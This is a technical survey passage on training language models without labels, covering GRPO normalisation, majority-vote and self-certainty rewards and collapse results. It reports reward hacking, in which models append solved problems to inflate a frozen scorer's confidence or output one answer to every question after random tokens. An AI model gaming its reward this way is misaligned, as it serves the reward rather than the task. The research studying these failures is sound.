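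Gold rewards and votes also differ in when they produce no update. With a gold reward, the update is zero if all eight responses are wrong, even if their answers differ. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. With a vote, the update is zero only if all eight responses give the same answer. If a problem is far too hard for the model and its eight wrong answers split 3–2–2–1, a gold reward produces no update, while a vote trains the model towards the wrong answer that happened to come up three times.

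Such cases are common on hard problems. In *TTPO*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the 2026 AIME and found that the majority answer was wrong for about 85% of prompts. In those cases, about 79% of the responses that disagreed with the majority were wrong too, so they conclude that lowering the probability of dissenting responses is usually right even when the majority is wrong. Suppose the eight responses about 36 split into five that answer eight, two that answer twelve and one that answers nine. The vote gives −1.29 to all three dissenters, which is appropriate for the two twelves but also penalises the nine, which is correct. Whenever the majority is wrong, every correct response is a dissenter and is penalised, even if 79% of the penalties fall on wrong responses.

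With a confidence reward, the response that answers nine would instead get a positive advantage if the model's predictions were more confident along it than along the other responses, and a negative one if they were less confident.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to the division by σ because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rewards are the same. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the mean. A 5–3 split gives advantages of +0.375 and −0.625, and a 7–1 split +0.125 and −0.875. In Bay and Yearick's terms, the length of the update becomes σ² instead of σ. Lopsided groups have smaller updates under both methods, but the division narrows the gap. The 5–3 group's update is 1.5 times as long as the 7–1 group's with the division, and 2.1 times as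 long without it. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the total gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. When the rewards come from votes, the groups that gain weight are those in which the model nearly always gives the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

The choice of normalisation may not matter much in practice when rewards are 0 or 1. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed GRPO's normalisation one piece at a time on a 1B model trained on GSM8K with gold rewards. After 80 updates, only Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO with both random seeds, by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points, about as much as the seeds differed from each other. A short run on one small model is weak evidence, but the arithmetic also suggests modest effects. In a group of eight with 0/1 rewards, σ is either zero or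 between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by between two and three.

σ has no such lower limit when the rewards are confidence scores. If four responses have self-certainties of 10, 12, 14 and 16, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 13.000, 13.002, 13.004 and 13.006 give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or change of scale. The mean squared advantage in a group is always 1 (unless all the scores are equal), so four nearly tied responses carry as much weight in the update as four that differ a great deal, even if the small differences are noise.

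Confidence training also continues to change the model after all the responses agree, because real-valued scores almost never tie exactly. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, 8, majority voting rewards them equally and the model doesn't change, but self-certainty still favours the response with the most confident predictions.

Normalisation does limit how much a single degenerate response can affect one update. In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.65 when G = 8. If one of the eight is a short, empty phrase with a far higher raw probability than the rest, it gets about +2.65 and the others get about −0.38 each, however extreme its score. Such responses will still become more common if they keep scoring highest in their groups.

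GRPO also discards the absolute level of confidence, so it treats a group in which the model was unsure of every response like one in which it was sure of every response. Some methods therefore reintroduce the level outside the advantage. *DE-Venus* averages confidence over each question to decide which questions enter training, and uses the confidence of each response as its reward. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces raw self-certainty with binary rewards built by comparing responses with their peers across ranked levels of certainty. It then filters out some responses and some whole groups before the GRPO update. Methods that combine several rewards must also choose whether to normalise each one separately or only their sum.

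Dividing by Tᵢ spreads each advantage over the tokens of the response, so each token of a long response gets a smaller share. Liu and colleagues show that with gold rewards this favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones, because length dilutes the penalty. With votes, long dissenting responses are penalised less per token. If the lone response that answers nine has 100 tokens, its advantage of −2.65 becomes −0.0265 per token, and with 400 tokens it would be a quarter of that. This division in the update is separate from the one inside averaged confidence rewards, so a method can use either without the other. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* lists EM-RL and EMPO among the methods that leave it out of the update.

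### One advantage for every token

The advantage Aᵢ has no subscript t because every token in a response gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome. In the divisor problem, a response might correctly factorise 36 as 2² × 3² and then multiply 2 by 4 instead of 3 by 3. If its answer wins the vote, the update reinforces both the correct factorisation and the multiplication error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an unsolved credit assignment problem, since one reward at the end of a long response does not show which tokens led to it.

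GRPO deals with it only statistically. If the factorisation appears equally often in responses that answer eight and in responses that answer nine, it contributes about equally to s̄₊ and s̄₋ and largely cancels out, leaving the steps where the two sets differ. The cancellation is rough in a small group. When Zhao and colleagues raised the number of responses per problem from 7 to 14, accuracy on MATH500 after training on self-certainty rose from 61.2% to 64.4%, which they attribute to less noisy advantages.

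Most so-called token-level confidence rewards are averaged over each response before they reach GRPO, so they too give every token in a response the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that gives tokens separate credit, using a reward at the end of each reasoning step. It normalises these rewards over the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. An early token and a late one in the same response can therefore have advantages of opposite sign. The step rewards came from a separately trained reward model, but the same calculation would work with a confidence score for each step. A token's advantage would then depend on the confidence scores for its own step and the steps after it.

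Several methods from 2026 give each token a separate signal that comes from the model itself, though some still need an answer key. *EP-GRPO* (2026) uses the difference between a token's log-probability under the current model and under the reference model as the signal for that token. The advantage from the outcome still determines whether that signal counts for or against the token. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) derives token-level rewards from the model's own responses, but a verifier also scores each response.

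Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, train a model without correct answers. Their method, CANON, samples 32 responses to each problem and finds the majority answer. From the responses that reach it, CANON picks the one with the highest mean log-probability and gives it to a frozen copy of the model as a reference solution. CANON then runs the copy on each of the 32 responses to get a next-token distribution at every position. Training moves the model, which is not given the reference solution, towards those distributions. This is *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another's predictions, so there is no reward or advantage. After training on 83 AMC problems, a 4B Qwen3 model went from 66.0% to 76.5% on the same problems, compared with 70.3% for TTRL. Gkountouras and colleagues also report a negative effect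 on problems where the model was confidently wrong.

TTPO combines distillation with GRPO. When a response agrees with the majority vote, TTPO distils from a copy of the model that has seen the majority answer. When a response disagrees, TTPO applies GRPO's negative advantages to only half of the tokens, chosen mainly because the model gave them low probability at points where its predictions were otherwise confident. This is meant to penalise the mistake without penalising the correct steps around it. Qwen3-1.7B's average on three competitions from 2025 and 2026 rose from 38.0% to 45.2% with TTPO, compared with 40.2% with TTRL. The TTPO and TTRL figures are from each run's best checkpoint, which can't be chosen without labels.

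Wang and colleagues warn that finer supervision can make a wrong vote more harmful. They say a wrong reward misleads the model once per response, while a teacher that has seen a wrong answer misleads it at every token. GRPO also applies a wrong reward to every token, but that reward can only make the whole response more or less likely, whereas the teacher's distributions specify which tokens at each position would lead to the wrong answer.

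### A scorer that changes with the model

Unlike a gold reward, an internal reward for a given piece of text usually changes during training, because the model that computes it is the one being trained. In self-rewarded training (SRT), described in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), each iteration samples new responses from the current model, takes a new vote and makes one update. A derivation that received a reward of 1 at the tenth update can receive 0 at the hundredth if a different answer has become more common by then.

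Sampling alone can also change the label. If the model answers eight with probability 0.6 and nine with probability 0.4, nine is the outright majority in about 17% of groups of eight samples, and another 23% are ties. On a problem like this, the direction of training can reverse from one update to the next while eight remains the more likely answer.

Researchers can compute confidence rewards with either a frozen or an updated scorer. A *frozen scorer* is a copy of the model from before training. It keeps the target fixed, but its weaknesses stay fixed too, and the policy can learn over the whole run to produce text that the scorer overrates, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' test with appended problems. An *updated scorer* is the current model. Its errors shift during training, which may make any one of them harder to exploit, but the standard also changes, and confidence can rise throughout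 the run without any gain in accuracy. This general rise does not make the updates larger, because after normalisation only differences within a group count.

Researchers can also dispense with rewards and differentiate the confidence score directly, using it as a loss. The difference is clearest from the full gradient of the expected score when the score r itself depends on the parameters:

∇E[r] = E[r · ∇ log π(y | x)] + E[∇r]

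The term r · ∇ log π(y | x) changes which responses the model writes. GRPO is built on this term and treats each reward as a fixed number. The term ∇r changes how confident the model is about text it has already written. Direct optimisation uses this term and needs no comparison between responses. In the earlier example of one-token responses, self-certainty gives every response the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to learn from, but direct optimisation would still sharpen the model's prediction. Votes have no ∇r term, because their 0s and 1s depend on the parameters only through the sampled answers.

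Zhao and colleagues compared optimising self-certainty directly with using it as a reward in GRPO. Direct optimisation raised the score quickly, and accuracy rose at first, but then the run collapsed. The GRPO version stayed stable and reached higher accuracy. This fits the formula, since direct optimisation can raise confidence on any text, while GRPO can raise it only through responses that score higher than others in their group.

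A frozen model is not always the worse choice. Gkountouras and colleagues froze their teacher because they had seen degenerate results when teacher and student shared parameters, whereas TTPO uses the current model as its teacher. The apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues probably arises because their frozen model is a scorer rather than a teacher. A policy can keep raising its score from a frozen scorer by finding increasingly strange text, but a student can at most match a frozen teacher. CANON's training was also very short, at roughly a dozen updates on the AMC problems.

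When the scorer is updated during training, the KL penalty is often the only part of the objective tied to a fixed model. Liu and colleagues dropped the penalty because a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the model drifts, but that reason does not apply to internal rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with four settings of β, the penalty's weight. Accuracy on MATH500 ranged only from 59.8% to 61.8%. On LiveCodeBench, which was outside the training material, the model scored 9.3% before training, 8.1% after training with no penalty and 15.3% with β at 0.005. The reference model may also change in some set-ups, because the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* periodically replaces it with the current model.

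### REINFORCE and RLOO

Some studies use REINFORCE or RLOO instead of GRPO. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, uses the reward minus a baseline as the advantage, with no clipping and no division by σ. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) applies this to groups, using the mean reward of the *other* responses as each response's baseline. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Bay and Yearick show that the result is the same as subtracting the full group mean and multiplying by G/(G − 1). RLOO's advantages are therefore Dr. GRPO's scaled up slightly by a constant, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

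Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO for SRT, with 32 responses to each prompt, while TTRL used GRPO with essentially the same majority-vote reward. In a group of eight that splits 7–1, RLOO gives the dissenting response an advantage of −1 and each majority response +0.14. In a 5–3 split, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.43. The penalty for a lone dissenting response is 1.4 times that for each dissenting response in the closer vote, compared with about twice under GRPO, so RLOO penalises rare answers less relative to common ones. The algorithms differ much more with confidence rewards. The four near-tied responses with self-certainties between 13.000 and 13.006 would have RLOO advantages of at most 0.004 in magnitude, so they would hardly affect the update compared with a group whose responses differ substantially in confidence.

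## What theory predicts for a single problem

One GRPO update changes a model only slightly, but each update rewards the answers that earlier updates made more common. Whether a wrong answer becomes entrenched depends on the combined effect of hundreds of updates. The mathematics is manageable for a single problem if we assume the model is learning nothing else.

### Repeated votes on one question

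He and colleagues start from the standard objective for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. If the rewards stay fixed, one policy solves this exactly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. The smaller β is, the faster that factor grows.

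A majority-vote reward is 1 or 0, so the factor is e^(1/β) for responses that reach the majority answer and 1 for all others. Let p be the total probability of the majority answer before the update. Its probability afterwards is

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which means that the odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β). He and colleagues then treat the new policy as the reference, sample from it, take another vote and repeat.

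Suppose a model has to count the divisors of 36. It gives the wrong answer, eight, with probability 40%, the correct answer, nine, with probability 35%, and various other answers the rest of the time. With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72:

| Full updates | Eight (wrong) | Nine (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
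| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The three updates have turned a lead of five percentage points into a ratio of 23 to 1. The calculation does not use correctness, so if the model had started with nine at 40% and eight at 35%, the same updates would have raised the probability of the correct answer, nine, to 93%.

In the limit of this process, according to a theorem by He and colleagues, all the probability ends up on responses that reach the initial majority answer, and those responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. The trained model then always answers eight, but it can still word its solutions in as many ways as the original model did when it answered eight.

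### The assumptions behind the limit

The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training (*majority stability*) and that every update raises that answer's probability (*effective learning*).

He and colleagues justify majority stability with the law of large numbers, and add that in practice even eight responses per vote are reasonably stable. That is doubtful when two answers are almost equally likely. In the example, the answer nine gets more votes than the answer eight in about 36% of groups of eight responses, and ties with it in another 16%. Nine would still get more votes in about 30% of groups of 64 and 3% of groups of 1,024. Since every update strengthens whichever answer won the vote, a lucky run of early votes could make nine the more probable answer, and further training would then favour it. With small groups, an initial lead therefore makes entrenchment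 more likely but does not guarantee it, so a correct answer with a narrow lead can lose that lead.

The theorem's condition of effective learning is too weak to guarantee the limit. A probability can rise at every update and still level off, as in the sequence 40%, 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on, which never passes 60%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, which requires the efficiency η, the fraction of the distance to the optimum that each update covers, to stay above some fixed positive minimum.

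The speed of convergence also depends on η. According to the theorem, the probability of all the other answers combined shrinks geometrically, by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update, or 0.37 when β = 1. The appendix derives that rate only for updates that go all the way to the optimum. Ordinary training makes one gradient step per vote and covers part of the distance, in which case the factor near the end of training is

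1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1 and η = 0.1, this is 0.94. Ten such updates raise the probability of the answer eight from 40% to 63%, about as much as a single full update does. Even full updates reach the stated rate only gradually. The first full update in the table multiplies the combined probability of the other answers by 0.59.

A fixed minimum for η is hard to justify under GRPO, because a group whose responses all give the same answer produces no update. Once the answer "eight" has a probability of 93%, about 56% of groups of eight responses are unanimous, and this share grows as the probability approaches 100%. Convergence may therefore be slower than geometric near the end, although its direction is the same.

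The theorem's KL penalty is also unusual in that each round takes the current policy as its reference, so the penalty limits the size of each step but not the total drift. If the reference were a frozen copy of the original model and β were 1, the optimum in the example would stay at 64% for as long as eight kept winning the vote. The choice of reference makes little difference at the values of β that researchers use. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set β to 0.005, and e^(1/0.005) is a number with 87 digits, so the majority answer could take nearly all the probability even with a frozen reference.

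To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH500 problems separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. The majority answers' shares of the responses rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 updates, and none stopped being the majority answer. These results, obtained with most of the sampling error removed, support the predicted direction and end point but not a steady rate. On one problem, the share rose from 18% to 26% between the tenth and fifteenth updates and then to 80% by the twentieth, and the other three problems had similar jumps.

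### Sampling error and modal error

Wang and colleagues study the reliability of majority-vote pseudo-labels. They separate the sampling error of a small vote from modal error, where the model's most probable answer (its *modal answer*) is wrong. They use a simplified setting in which a question has only two possible answers, the number of responses m is odd, and the model does not change during sampling.

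Let ρ be the probability that a single response is correct. The modal answer is correct if ρ is above one half and wrong if ρ is below it. Let V be the probability that the vote picks the answer that is not modal. Wang and colleagues show that

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

so V falls exponentially as m grows, and falls faster when the model has a clear favourite. If the modal answer is correct, the label is wrong with probability V. If the modal answer is wrong, the label is wrong with probability 1 − V, because only an unrepresentative sample can then produce the correct label. The exact probabilities for a 60–40 split show how differently extra samples act in the two cases:

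| Responses per vote | Chance of a wrong label if ρ = 60% | Chance of a wrong label if ρ = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

As more responses are sampled per problem, the average rate of wrong labels across a set of problems approaches the share of problems for which the model's modal (most likely) answer is wrong. If that share is 30%, more sampling moves the error rate towards 30% rather than zero. Wang and colleagues include this share in an upper bound on the error of a model trained on the labels with direct preference optimisation. Extra samples cannot shrink this part of the bound, though the trained model's actual error may be lower than the bound. The distinction between errors from limited sampling and errors from a wrong modal answer concerns the labels themselves, so it applies equally to votes used in GRPO.

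They illustrate each kind of error with a training run. On AMC problems, raising the number of responses from 16 to 32 and 64 made a small maths model's labels less variable and its accuracy steadier. On AIME 2025, a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters had almost no correct labels throughout training, yet the share of responses that agreed with the majority rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Because accuracy started so low, the run clearly shows growing agreement on wrong answers but is weak evidence of how much a competent model could lose.

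Wang and colleagues' analysis covers sampling error within one update but not feedback between updates, while He and colleagues' theorem covers the feedback but not the sampling error. Together they suggest that group size matters most when the model only narrowly favours one answer. If that answer is wrong, a large group makes it almost certain to win the vote, while a small group leaves the result partly to chance. A wrong answer with a wide lead will win nearly every vote at any practical group size.

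### When likely responses are good ones

Concentrating probability is useful if a model's most likely output is better than its typical one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) develop this more favourable account in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They accept that a model cannot gain information by training on its own outputs, but argue that training can make the information it already has easier to access.

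Their argument is that computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every model. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response. Suppose a model starts a response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it splits evenly between three continuations, and after B it has only one. The most probable response starts with B and has a probability of 40%, but greedy decoding picks A and produces a response with a probability of 20%. A model may therefore contain a good response that rarely appears in its usual outputs.

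Huang and colleagues reward a response with its log-probability under a frozen copy of the base model, and study two ways of training on this score. The first samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the likeliest one and fine-tunes the model to reproduce it. The second uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, for which the optimum is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares the probability of every response and rescales the results to sum to 1. As β approaches zero, the probability of the most likely response approaches 1.

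In this theory, training succeeds if the model puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the most likely response for all but a fraction ε of prompts. (This ε is a tolerance, unrelated to the ε in GRPO's clipping.) In practice, a δ below one half is enough, because greedy decoding is then certain to return the most likely response.

The cost depends on how often the base model already produces that response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*:

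C = E[1/π_base(y* | x)]

where y* is the likeliest response to x and the average runs over prompts. If every likeliest response has a probability of one in a thousand, C is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C/ε². Fine-tuning on the likeliest of N responses comes close to this limit. The reinforcement learning version also needs a margin between the likeliest response and the runner-up, and its cost grows with the inverse square of that margin. Fine-tuning on selected responses does not need one, because it picks the likelier of two sampled responses however small the difference.

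For long responses, C can be very large. If the most likely response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its inverse probability is about 1.4 billion. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyse the weaker goal of reaching a response almost as likely as the best one, which requires much less coverage. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on C if the class of models has a suitable structure.

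All these guarantees concern finding the likeliest response, not whether it is correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their framing tacitly assumes the likeliest response is useful. In support, they found that on problems from the MATH collection, correct responses from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had noticeably higher log-probabilities than its incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, they also found that choosing the likeliest of 50 sampled responses was often more accurate than greedy decoding. These are averages, so the likeliest response can still be wrong on many individual problems. The assumption can also fail more broadly. When He and colleagues used whole-response probability as the reward, for example, the model became confident but its answers became too brief.

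The most likely response may not contain the most likely answer, so the two accounts can predict opposite results for the same problem. Suppose the 40% of responses that answer eight consist of 400 different derivations, each with a probability of 0.1%. One standard derivation of nine has a probability of 2%, and every other derivation has 0.1%. Majority voting raises eight from 40% to 64% in one full update with β = 1. Squaring the probabilities of the responses and renormalizing gives nine 53% and eight 29%, so the correct answer overtakes the wrong one. The reverse can happen just as easily if one wrong derivation has a high probability and the correct answer is spread over many unlikely derivations. The choice of internal reward can therefore determine which answer becomes dominant, even though both rewards sharpen the same model.

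### What the entropy results establish

Two of Zhang and colleagues' three proofs that confidence rewards reduce entropy use an approximation for a *tabular softmax policy*, which stores a separate score θ for every option in every context and converts the scores into probabilities. After a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(y | x), Δθ_y)

where Δθ_y is the change in the score of option y. If an update mostly raises the scores of options that were already likely, entropy falls. If it mostly raises unlikely ones, entropy rises.

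Average entropy does not require this approximation, because the expected reward is by definition the negative of the policy's entropy. Maximising the expected reward therefore minimises the entropy.

For self-certainty, Zhang and colleagues directly differentiate the divergence from the uniform distribution. With K options, the derivative with respect to the score of option y is π(y | x) − 1/K, so an update raises the scores of options with probability above 1/K and lowers the scores of those below it. Entropy falls unless the distribution is already uniform, because the covariance between a probability and its logarithm cannot be negative.

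The proof for mean log-probability also assumes *natural policy gradient*, a version of the policy gradient that changes each score in proportion to its advantage. Entropy then falls if more likely responses receive larger advantages. Zhang and colleagues state that the reward produces this correlation but do not derive it, and differences in length can reverse it. Suppose a model has two possible responses, a 10-token response with a probability of 60% and a 100-token response with a probability of 40%. Their mean log-probabilities are −0.051 and −0.009. The longer, less likely response gets the higher reward, so a small update moves the model towards an even split and raises its entropy.

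These results also do not strictly apply to GRPO. The proposition on average entropy concerns the objective, and the proof for self-certainty follows the gradient of the score itself, whereas GRPO treats scores as fixed numbers and only compares responses. The propositions therefore describe what the rewards favour but do not guarantee that each GRPO update lowers entropy. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, entropy fell steadily with all three rewards, so the tendency seems to hold in practice.

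He and colleagues claim more broadly that all internal rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, but their full proof covers only majority voting. For several other rewards they sketch a proof that assumes a more probable response always receives a higher reward. If it does, each update widens the gap between likely and unlikely responses, so training keeps favouring the same responses. Mean log-probability, which they include in this group, does not always meet this assumption when lengths differ, as with the two responses of 10 and 100 tokens. They leave self-certainty for separate analysis. These gaps matter in practice because length-averaged rewards can favour repetitive filler, and favouring it hardly sharpens the original model's preferences.

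Even when entropy falls, the drop doesn't indicate which answer is becoming more likely. In the divisor example, the entropy over the three answer categories drops from 1.56 bits to 0.43 after three full updates, whether eight or nine is the most likely answer at the start.

### Problems that share parameters

These results treat each problem as if it had its own parameters. Zhang and colleagues do this explicitly with a tabular policy, He and colleagues track the majority answer to one prompt, and Wang and colleagues average over prompts without modelling how training on one affects another. A neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training it on a question about the divisors of 36 can also change its answers about the divisors of 48.

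If problems were independent, complete sharpening on majority votes would bring average accuracy to the share of problems whose initial majority was correct, as in the earlier example of 100 problems. Accuracy might dip late in training if the model took longer to converge on wrong majorities than on correct ones, but there would be no general breakdown. He et al. write that amplified errors lead to model collapse, but their theorem by itself predicts only that the model becomes fixed on wrong answers to problems where the majority was wrong.

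In one check, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, used a single vote to fix a label for each prompt, and made 1,024 small updates from those labels. The model came to agree completely with the labels, as the formula for the optimum predicts, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. They designed the run to be extreme, and ordinary training samples new responses far more often, so the result is a poor guide to what usually happens. Still, a theorem about one prompt cannot explain why training on some problems ruined accuracy on others.

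Shared parameters can also help. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, models learned to solve problems on which their initial majority answer had been wrong. The researchers tentatively attribute this to reasoning carried over from related problems. A theory that treats each problem separately rules out such improvement if the majority is stable. To predict the outcome for a whole training set, a theory also has to include error coherence, which is how much wrong labels on different problems push the shared parameters in the same direction.

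## Training runs without labels compared with runs on correct answers

To compare the two methods, researchers usually train copies of one model on the same problems with the same algorithm. They reward one copy for matching the correct answers and give another rewards computed from its own outputs, then test both on problems with known answers. In some of these experiments, the copies finish with similar scores. In others, the copy trained without labels does well at first but later breaks down and gives the same answer to every question.

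### A short run on self-certainty

The most favourable results come from Intuitor, a method by Zhao and colleagues that uses self-certainty as the only reward. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH, which is also the source of MATH500. Each update used seven responses to each of 128 problems, and training ran for 58 updates, or one pass through the data. They trained other copies of the model with gold rewards or with rewards from majority votes. The table shows accuracy in per cent. CRUXEval-O tests whether a model can predict a program's output.

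| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Gold rewards | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority votes | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On MATH500, the model trained with majority-vote rewards scored the same as the one trained with rewards for correct answers. The model trained with self-certainty rewards scored 2.4 points lower, a difference of 12 problems out of 500. Each model answered each problem only once, using greedy decoding, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

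Self-certainty did best on code. Zhao and colleagues think it generalises better because it scores the whole response, while a gold reward depends only on the final answer. The self-certainty model also began to explain its approach in words before writing a program. The gold-reward model usually wrote code straight away, and sometimes returned the template blank. The self-certainty model was trained on maths and scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as a copy trained with self-certainty on programming problems, so the gain probably had little to do with learning to program. The advantage disappeared in larger models. At 7B, self-certainty scored 19.0% and gold rewards 20.0%, and at 14B they scored 30.0% and 29.6%.

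The near parity in maths held up better across models:

| Accuracy on competition maths (%) | Before training | Gold rewards | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

The smallest model's huge gain is partly a matter of format, since it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense before training.

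The 3B model trained on self-certainty made its gains early. After ten updates it scored 61.8% on MATH500, compared with 59.6% for the model trained on gold rewards. The remaining 48 updates brought no further improvement, and it finished at 61.2%. Over the same period its GSM8K score fell from 81.1% to 79.2%, while the gold-reward model's rose from 75.8% to 82.6%. Zhao and colleagues present the fast start as an advantage of a reward that takes account of every token. The training schedule made the later plateau more likely, because it reduced the learning rate towards the end.

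They also looked for signs that training had made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to correctness and found none. On MATH500, self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better in the model trained on it than in the gold-reward model, even though its confidence had risen overall. Over 58 updates, the variation in correctness within each group fell by about the same amount under both rewards, so self-certainty did not make the model noticeably more uniform than an answer key did. These results are averages over all problems, and the model could have become more fixed in a few confident mistakes without much effect on the averages.

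Stopping early does not fully explain the live scorer's success. In the frozen-scorer test described earlier, each update used 224 responses, so the model found the trick of appending a solved problem after about 22,000 responses. The main run used about 52,000. The live scorer also kept the 3B model near its peak through a second pass over the data.

But the method was sensitive to the training setup. With the original settings, the larger Qwen models broke down at the start of training. The 7B model already tended to solve the problem it was given and then move on to an unrelated one, and the reward strengthened this habit. Training ran smoothly after Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and roughly doubled the number of responses per problem. With a learning rate three times higher, the 7B model improved briefly and then declined. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B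 stayed at near-zero accuracy throughout training. The paper also gives two values, ten times apart, for each of the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty, so anyone repeating the main experiment has to choose between them.

Self-certainty may be more useful as preparation for gold rewards than as a replacement. One pass on self-certainty followed by one on gold rewards brought the 3B model to 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes on gold rewards. Averaging the two kinds of advantage within a single pass gave 63.2%, slightly below gold rewards alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first pass makes the model's reasoning more coherent, which makes it easier to pick out correct lines of reasoning with gold rewards, but it would take more than one run to establish this.

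### Majority votes on the test problems

TTRL uses majority voting to train a model on the test problems themselves, without their answers, and then measures accuracy on the same problems. This overlap is less of a concern than it would otherwise be, because no correct answers enter the training. A model could be trained this way on a batch of hard questions before giving its final answers.

According to Zhao and colleagues, TTRL mainly showed that training on votes could match training on gold answers in this setting. Teams that later ran TTRL as a baseline found smaller gains, of about four points in the CANON experiments and two in the TTPO experiments. These figures may understate what TTRL can do, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's.

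He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL's reward on 40 AMC problems. Agreement and accuracy rose together and then levelled off, and accuracy also improved on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on. When they used DAPO-17k instead, the same reward led to a decline later in training. This difference may depend on the size of the training set.

If training only made the model more likely to give its existing majority answer to each problem, single responses could not become more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Training on the test problems appears to do more, since Shafayat and colleagues found that it also improved the accuracy of the vote itself. More majorities must therefore have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Such corrections are possible because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem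 can change its answers to others.

### A longer run on votes

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on separate sets of problems, as one would with rewards based on correct answers. Their SRT experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training on mathematical text. Each update used 32 responses to each of 16 problems. They compared three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from the AIME contests of 1983 to 2023, and the 17,398 in DAPO. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems, with 32 responses to each problem.

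With the MATH and AIME data, the runs trained on majority votes and on gold rewards reached about the same peak accuracy, roughly double the original model's. With DAPO, accuracy in the two runs also rose together at first. Somewhere between 400 and 600 updates, the majority-vote run's accuracy peaked and began to fall, while the gold-reward run's kept rising slowly. The majority-vote run's peak accuracy was about 75% of the gold-reward run's final accuracy.

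Accuracy fell suddenly, and at the same time the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random tokens followed by a final answer that was nearly the same for every question. A vote scores only the final answer, so the reward did not depend on whether the text before it made sense. The training objective included a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.001 was too small to prevent the breakdown.

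Shafayat and colleagues attribute the collapse to the perfect reward a model earns by giving the same answer to every problem. A model would earn the same reward if it always gave each problem its own fixed answer, but a single answer for all problems is probably easier to learn, because one rule then makes the model's responses agree even on problems where they would otherwise differ.

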